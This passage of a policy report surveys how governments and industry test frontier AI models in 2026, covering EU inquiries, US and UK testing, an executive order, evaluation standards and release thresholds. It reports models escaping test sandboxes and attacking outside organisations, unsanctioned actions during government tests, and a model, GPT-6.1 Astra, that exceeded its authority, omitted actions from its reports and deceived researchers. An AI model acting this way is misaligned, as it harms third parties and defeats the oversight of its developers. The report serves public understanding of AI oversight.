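The first major dispute is about tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

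Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. One subject of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on such incidents and on how well people can monitor new models. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, how these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

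Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree with the Commission's apparent view of its powers because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. On their reading, the Commission could examine the test results a developer reports at release but couldn't punish the developer for running the tests unsafely. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

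The code gives the Commission some support, since signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. But a voluntary code probably can't extend the Act to activities it exempts. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that a developer had released a model without properly considering what happened in the tests.

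The outcome will also affect internal deployment. The chapter's commitments refer to a developer's use of a model as well as its release, but the first full assessment may not be due until just before the model goes on the market. If the exemption covers everything before that point, a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before having to complete the assessment.

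## United States government testing, from agreements to an unpublished framework

No US federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. The government has instead tested models under voluntary agreements since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. That same month his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another. Agencies finished the review's rules in August, but the White House has not published them.

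### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements on 5 May 2026. The new agreements provide for "pre-deployment evaluations and other research", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

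Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) summarises the terms. CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. For national security tests, developers may supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government can participate through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security, and some testing can take place in classified environments.

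Testers can turn the safeguards off to measure an ability that a filter would hide. They also need results with the safeguards on to judge the product, because a very capable model with weak safeguards is more worrying than a weak model with none.

Classified testing is useful when the right answers are secret. To judge whether a model's advice about a weapon would work, an evaluator may have to compare it with information that the government can't share with a company's testers. But the company may then learn that its model did badly without learning exactly why.

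CAISI focuses on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in models from rival countries. NIST's description does not include loss of human control or large-scale manipulation, both of which signatories of the European code must consider.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. The agreements have therefore led to a good deal of independent testing, which a developer's own report can't provide. But the published terms don't set a score at which a developer should withhold a model, and they don't let CAISI stop a release. CAISI shares its findings to encourage voluntary improvements. A developer that gets a bad result can add safeguards, delay the launch, or release the model anyway, unless Congress passes one of the bills that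 would give CAISI legal powers.

### What CAISI has published

The public can read only a small part of this work. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and UK AISI announced both evaluations on its website. The newer assessments on NIST's website cover Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro (which CAISI evaluated in April 2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

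A press report in June 2026 said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If they did, the instruction either had exceptions or didn't last. CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, together with UK AISI, and updated it on 12 August. It also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. But both models are Chinese, so officials could still be holding back findings about American ones.

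*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Testers give the model a flaw and measure how far it gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 didn't reach that stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

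The second test is a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models had completed it in six or seven.

These samples are small. If each attempt is independent, one success in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the true success rate. No successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The institutes call the results preliminary. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models is clearer than exactly how well either performs.

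To compare models over time, the institutes also combine results from several benchmarks into a single scale. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so for a difference of *D* points:

ratio of the odds = 10^(*D*/400)

If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model rated 200 points higher should solve it 76% of the time, and a model rated 400 points higher should solve it 91% of the time. The scale does not define a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

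The assessment concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. It adds that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes do not say whether that level of risk is acceptable.

They tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities. A customer using the public version of an American model would probably get less help than its score suggests.

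Moonshot released Kimi K3 a week before the institutes published their assessment, and planned to publish the model's weights four days afterwards. The assessment could serve as a warning about the model, but it came too late to be a pre-release test.

### UK AISI's testing and the international network

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, nine months before CAISI announced its first agreements. As with CAISI, developers give it access voluntarily. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in which the British and American institutes look for weaknesses in a system and the company fixes them. Developers have a reason to take part even without a law, because they get expert advice on a weakness before an attacker finds it.

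The two institutes differ more in what they publish. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of test results to show how fast AI capabilities are improving. This helps governments plan for the next few years, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular model was ready for release. CAISI's recent assessments cover individual models, though mostly not the ones American companies sell.

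UK AISI has also started to test the protections that companies use internally. In July 2026 it described early lessons from red-teaming the monitors inside frontier AI companies. This is one of the few kinds of outside testing that could reveal problems with internal deployment.

Government testing can cause harm. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. The institute changed its testing procedures as a result. CAISI has since published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST's list of recent news.

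The international network of institutes works mainly on shared methods, such as the guidance on automated evaluations that its members discussed in Seoul. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. Only the British and American institutes took part in the pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Limiting access is understandable, because each additional government that receives an unreleased model makes a leak more likely. The institutes can still use joint exercises on public models to check whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same test.

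### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about defending computer systems, but Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review of frontier models.

Clause 3(a) of the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause covers no other capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was unusually good at helping to design a biological virus but mediocre at hacking.

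The same process determines when a model should become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. The NSA director does not have to consult the director of NIST about the threshold, although the NIST director takes part in the wider process. The order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then.

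Exceeding this threshold earns a model a designation that only brings it into the voluntary review. It does not mean the model has failed, and the order contains no recommendation that the developer withhold it.

Under clause 3(b) of the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to qualify as a covered model. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This partner release comes before the public release, but news reports usually leave it out and describe the access as 30 days before release. If a company planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September at the earliest. The company could also offer the government only a week, because 30 days is a maximum. The order sets no length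 for the stage in which only partners have the model.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order also directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

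The reasoning is that defenders should have a powerful model before attackers do. A bank could use it to find and repair a flaw in its payment software before anyone else had the model. A delay of a few weeks can serve this purpose even if the review doesn't establish that the model is safe. But the advantage disappears if attackers already have a comparable model.

Clause 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but because the disclaimer covers only that section, they keep any powers they have under other laws, including export controls.

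Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thought the NSA had wrongly classified its model could not sue under the order, although other laws might give it grounds to sue.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.

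The ban was directed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, so taking the models offline was probably the safest way for Anthropic to comply. The models came back on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew them.

While they were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-5.6 series. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed leaks about a restricted launch, in which only a small group of organisations that federal officials had vetted would get the models at first. OpenAI was acting under pressure from the administration. It said this was the best way to work with the government towards wider access, but that it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

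Anthropic received a binding order under export control law, while OpenAI accepted a request. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had used that power against a competitor, so it is hard to say how freely it did so.

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, written between the two events, said the administration was shaping the industry "through case-by-case interventions without clear rules". The administration then began to negotiate voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. The *Financial Times* reported the talks in early July, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The companies in those talks already knew that the government might intervene without an agreed standard.

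### What is known of the August framework

The White House said in early August that it had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and that an official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. Officials then went through the finished text with industry at staff-level meetings. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to Axios.

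| Question | Executive order, June 2026 | Framework, according to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above the NSA's threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Does it cover open models? | No separate rule | No |
| How does access work? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review, with secure storage and detailed access logs |
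| Who does the review? | Several agencies, with the NSA setting the threshold | Officials from across the administration |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The government and developer choose them | Unclear |

Axios' *Scoop* found no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A company's new model might rank third on hacking tests and first on biology tests. It could be state of the art in one field, in both, or in neither if officials look only at the best overall model. The answer would also change over time, because a model that leads in August may be ordinary by December. The NSA's classified threshold may settle some of these cases, but only for companies that officials choose to tell.

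Axios reports that "employees" would have limited access to the models during the review, but does not specify whether these are the developer's staff or the government's. Limiting access for the developer's staff would restrict internal deployment, which the order does not mention, while limiting it for government staff would mainly protect the developer against leaks.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A nearly finished model gives better evidence of what customers will receive, but testing an earlier version would leave more time to fix problems. The developer would also be less likely to have announced a launch date it was reluctant to change.

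The framework's largest known gap is that it excludes open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and neither the developer nor the government can recall it. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, which the developer can still change or switch off. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

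There are also reasons to begin with closed models, but they don't explain why the framework should exclude an American open model that exceeds the NSA's threshold. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model intended for open release, performed well below the best closed American models on the July cyber tests, so reviewers would probably find a new hacking ability in a closed model first. The government also can't compel a Chinese company to take part in a voluntary American review, and reviewing only American open models would put them at a disadvantage.

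It is also unclear whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework might prevent developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect UK AISI, which depends on voluntary access to the same companies' models. When Axios asked about partner status, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

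### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Critics, including think tanks that disagree about much else, argue that American developers of frontier models now need the government's permission in practice, whatever the order says. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours light regulation, calls the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the framework is voluntary "in name only".

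Developers could have a financial incentive to take part in a review that is voluntary in law. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the government will withdraw its model if it skips the review, and a withdrawal would cost it $500 million, the expected loss from skipping is $50 million. A company that cared only about its profits would therefore take part whenever the delay cost less than that. After the events of June, developers have good reason to think the chance of withdrawal is above zero.

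The administration describes the framework as voluntary and can cite clause 3(c) in support. In September Trump praised developers' "tremendous self-policing", and he continues to oppose federal legislation on AI. Calling the framework voluntary is consistent with the order, which contains no penalty for a developer that ignores the review, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened to Anthropic.

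Just Security, a website on law and national security, also doubts that the order could create a licence, because a president needs authority from a law to impose one and the order invokes no such law. It expects courts to block any attempt. Anthropic's models went offline because the government used a separate power that Congress had granted. A court might have disagreed with that use of the power, but a company whose main product is offline may prefer a quick settlement to a long case.

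Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* presents the two June cases as early uses of the new system. This is doubtful, at least for the framework itself, because both cases happened before agencies had finished it. The cases are better evidence that the government will intervene without a framework than that companies must follow this one.

A company in China knows that officials must accept its filing before it launches a chatbot. An American developer can legally release a model without contacting anyone, but it doesn't know whether officials will object afterwards, or on what grounds. A formal licence would at least give the developer a decision before launch, and usually published criteria and a way to appeal.

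The present system is therefore most like licensing for a company with a closed frontier model and many foreign customers, since export controls would hurt it most. A small developer, or one that publishes its weights, may never have to deal with the review. The best evidence that the review is voluntary would be a leading developer openly declining to take part and then releasing its model without interference.

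RANE, a risk consultancy, objects that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their own models abroad. A short delay for one model would probably have little effect on that competition, but foreign customers who lost access to Claude for 19 days without warning may think harder about depending on an American supplier.

### The case for secrecy and the attempts to end it

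The order makes the benchmark classified, which is reasonable because publishing the hacking tasks could contaminate future tests, reveal flaws that nobody has fixed, or show foreign governments which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous.

These reasons apply less well to the framework, which sets out procedures. The order does not classify the framework. Asked why the White House would not publish it, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official might have had stronger reasons, such as protecting details of how companies store their models, but gave none in the quoted reply.

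Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies will receive the framework's details. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules and their smaller competitors have not. A start-up can ask the government whether its model is likely to qualify, but it must first suspect that the model might. By then it may have promised customers a launch date that leaves no time for a review. Developers of open models were largely absent from the preview, even though the framework defines how it treats them.

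Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat companies equally. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies for information about the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes the concern that secrecy could hide corruption or political manipulation of AI models. No public evidence shows that either has happened. But a government that can delay a company's main product has a lot of influence over that company, and published rules would make it easier to notice if officials misused that influence.

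The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Even if the review is rigorous, a hospital that buys a reviewed model can't find out what the reviewers tested or concluded.

The government could publish the procedures without the test questions. It could say which kinds of models are covered, how long a review takes, who makes the final decision and how a company can challenge it. NIST already does something like this in its AITE programme, which it announced publicly while keeping the test data private. Chinese regulators also keep their test questions secret, but companies can read the national standard.

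Several groups have tried to get the text released. A coalition from the left and right called for its publication, and in September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit. But in early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined in a letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

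### The September accord and its first deadlines

The administration has been more open about a second set of voluntary promises. In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, give the staff who do this enough authority, bring in independent auditors, and have a board committee review progress.

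The accord followed incidents over the summer in which models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. It covers a risk that the order's benchmark doesn't, since a model can be dangerous because of what it does without instructions as well as how well it can hack. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

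The accord's signatories only partly overlap with the companies that have CAISI agreements. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers with agreements.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

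According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They could apply well before release, because the summer's incidents happened during testing. But the announced commitments do not specify a test, set a maximum number of failures, or require a delay if an auditor finds a model unsafe.

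A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have nothing definite to check the company against. That month could be useful if the company lets the auditor comment on the draft standards. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

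## Industry standards and how far developers follow published tests

Developers of frontier models mostly use their own safety frameworks to decide whether to release a model. Industry groups and non-profits have published documents on how to run tests, how to report them and who should carry them out, but no developer has to use these documents. One of them, the AILuminate benchmark, grades chatbots mainly by comparison with other systems, and its grades don't establish whether a chatbot is safe enough to release.

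### The Frontier Model Forum's sequence of tests

The Frontier Model Forum published its guidance on capability assessments in April 2025, based mainly on its member companies' existing practices. Developers can run its three kinds of test in sequence. They start by comparing the model with an older one, which takes few resources, and move on to tests of bottlenecks and then to a simulation with novices only if the earlier tests are inconclusive. The simulation can also show whether the planned safeguards would be enough. In practice, developers may run several kinds of test at once.

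For the comparison, the Forum mentions LAB-Bench, which consists of practical tasks from biology research, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that might interest someone trying to make a weapon. The Forum advises developers to word the same request in several ways, in case the wording affects the result. It also recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and those who build it.

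A new model can pass the comparison by performing about as well as an older one that has adequate safeguards, provided the new one will have them too. Small gains could add up unnoticed if the company keeps replacing the older model in the comparison. If it allows a difference of two points, and each of ten new models scores two points above the last, all ten pass even though the tenth scores 20 points above the model the company originally examined. The company can avoid this by always comparing with the last model that went through the full set of tests.

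The Forum's guidance sets no threshold and allows any other method that rigorously connects the evidence to a conclusion about safety, so it is hard for a developer to depart from it. Members' tests probably resemble the guidance, but that is weak evidence that the guidance influenced them, because it describes their tests.

In another report in the same series, the Frontier Model Forum covers assessments by outsiders, which can confirm a developer's findings, add an independent method or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum recommends these assessments "where appropriate", which in effect lets the developer decide when to use them.

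### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a consortium that produces benchmarks for the AI industry. Testers give a chatbot prompts from 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, suicide, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Software then checks whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules.

The chatbot's grade depends on how often it breaks the rules compared with a "reference model", as set out in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The reference combines the results of two small models whose weights anyone can download, chosen because they did best on the test among models of that kind. If the reference model broke the rules in 4% of its answers, the grades would work out like this:

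| Grade | Violating answers compared with the reference | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Above 12% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | Above 6%, up to 12% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 2% to 6% |
| Very Good or Excellent | Fewer than half as many | Below 2% |

A chatbot that gave violating answers 5% of the time would be graded "Good". If MLCommons later switched to a reference with a rate of only 2%, the cutoff for "Good" would be 3%, and the same chatbot would drop to "Fair". Relative grades are useful to a customer choosing between products because they keep up with what is achievable. They are less useful for a release decision, because many chatbots could be graded "Good" even if the whole industry's chatbots were unsafe.

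Each item in MLCommons' general-purpose test is a single prompt and a single answer, and the first version was only in English. The test leaves out hazards that emerge over a longer conversation, and because it covers only written answers, it can't show what an agent would do with access to a bank account. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells readers not to rely solely on the benchmark to assess safety.

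Several frontier models received grades of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal conditions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But every model tested did worse when the testers used prompts designed to get around its safeguards. A developer using AILuminate as a release test would need to set a limit for both conditions. The grading doesn't require this, and a published grade doesn't show that the developer considered that grade before launch.

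### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluators, so a model cannot pass or fail it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published the standard with a checklist on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, founded and chairs the Forum.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest. One question on the checklist is whether any staff doing the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

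The known users of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) are evaluators. The document links to early adoption by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but names no developer that has adopted it. METR includes the standard's checklist in published reports, so outsiders can see how METR answered it, which they can't do for most voluntary standards.

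Bak-Coleman (2026) points out gaps in the checklist in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Its employment question covers only current jobs. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could correctly answer "No" to that question. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

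The rule on control also has a gap, because it applies only to the developer under test, not to its competitors. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

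Bak-Coleman (2026) raises a wider objection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that many of the Forum's twelve members belong to a network connected to the AI industry by donors and by people who move between organisations. Some of these ties are hard to avoid, since many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a company that makes one. Banning all such ties might leave too few evaluators. However, asking evaluators to disclose past jobs and current job offers would take little effort and would let readers judge for themselves.

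The Forum's open letter of September 2026 is stricter in some ways. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want all frontier companies to accept "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with as much access as its highly privileged employees. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and their pay should not depend on the findings. Companies could remove material from a published report only for a limited time, and only to protect things like security, privacy and intellectual property.

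### STREAM for test reports and AIUC-1 for agents

STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. Researchers wrote it in 2025 after consulting experts in government, universities and AI companies. It doesn't require a particular test or set a maximum score.

Under STREAM, the imaginary chatbot company that got 0.9 on Method C would have to explain how the 200 questions relate to a real threat, how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well people did on the same questions, and how the result affected the company's conclusion. A reader could then judge whether the 0.9 reflected low ability or careless testing. Even if developers don't adopt STREAM, outsiders can use its criteria to judge their reports.

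STREAM covers benchmarks but not red teaming or studies of novices, although many of the same considerations apply to those. It starts with chemistry and biology partly because developers agree more about thresholds there than in other fields. According to the paper, it should be fairly easy for others to adapt to cybersecurity.

AIUC-1 is a standard for companies that sell or use AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which works on insurance for agents, wrote it. Its requirements cover matters such as security, reliability and privacy, and an outside auditor can check whether a company meets them. The standard applies to finished products and doesn't set a capability level at which a developer should withhold a frontier model.

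The link to insurance gives AIUC-1 an advantage over the other documents. An insurer loses money if an agent it covers passes the tests and then causes damage, so it has a reason to choose tests that predict damage. But policies normally have a maximum payout. An insurer whose maximum is $50 million has little more reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $50 million one, so insurance is a poor way to set thresholds for the severe risks in safety frameworks.

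### The Seoul commitments and the twelve published frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish policies for testing their models for severe risks and managing those risks. Each company was to choose thresholds for intolerable risk and not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. The commitments did not set common thresholds or create a body to check compliance.

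By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR recorded which of nine elements each policy contained.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a model | 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
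| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full ability | 7 |

Six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42. The policy of the Canadian developer Cohere contains four. The elements that all 12 companies included are also the easiest to accept, since a company can update its policy and add safeguards without cancelling a launch.

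Two of the nine companies with thresholds, xAI and the coding start-up Magic, had not committed to bringing out a model's full ability in testing. METR also singles out these two for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. A model can stay under a numerical limit because the testers didn't try very hard, even though such a limit looks stricter than a description in words.

METR's comparison covers companies' written policies, so a company could include all nine elements and ignore them. Evidence of what companies do often comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) contains OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire for a safety ranking. OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model, as well as the final launch candidates, to outside assessors including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British institutes.

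### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people make biological weapons. METR quotes the thresholds as worded in December 2025.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Compared with what | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated in the definition | Strengthen security and limits on use |
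| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Novices with a basic relevant background | The tools available in 2021 | Add sufficient safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Reduce the risk |

None of the three contains a score, so each developer has to decide what counts as "significantly" helping a novice, or as "meaningful" assistance.

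The choice of baseline can greatly change how much risk a new model appears to add. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a stand-in for a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 25% could with the AI models already on sale, and 30% could with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points to the 2021 figure but only five to the figure for current models. A company that used current products as its baseline could release one slightly more dangerous model after another and find only a small increase each time. The fixed baselines used by OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem.

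OpenAI and Anthropic each have a higher threshold as well. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release them. This matters for internal deployment, which most testing standards don't cover. Anthropic's CBRN-4 concerns models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state with its weapons programme.

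METR describes tests of older models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and used LAB-Bench. OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, which put the models at "medium" risk. It later judged that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

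### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and the other on reporting the actions it took during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model also tried to deceive researchers in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

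People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and both failures matter most in that kind of work. A user who is watching an assistant send an email nobody asked for can object at once, but may never find out if the assistant sends it during six hours of unsupervised work and then leaves it out of its summary.

The case is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a release, even one scheduled for the following month. The decision may have cost OpenAI less than it appeared to. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, so customers already had something new to buy. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

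It is less clear which standard the model failed. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR compared tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Exceeding authority and leaving things out of a report don't clearly fall under any of them. OpenAI probably applied a separate internal standard or a newer version of the framework. Either way, nobody could have predicted the decision from the December 2025 summary of the framework.

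"The bar" also seems to have depended partly on the previous model, since Jain described the results by comparison with it. A relative standard stops a company from releasing a worse model. But it would allow a new model that deceives users as often as the old one did, and customers couldn't learn from it how often that is.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's own threshold

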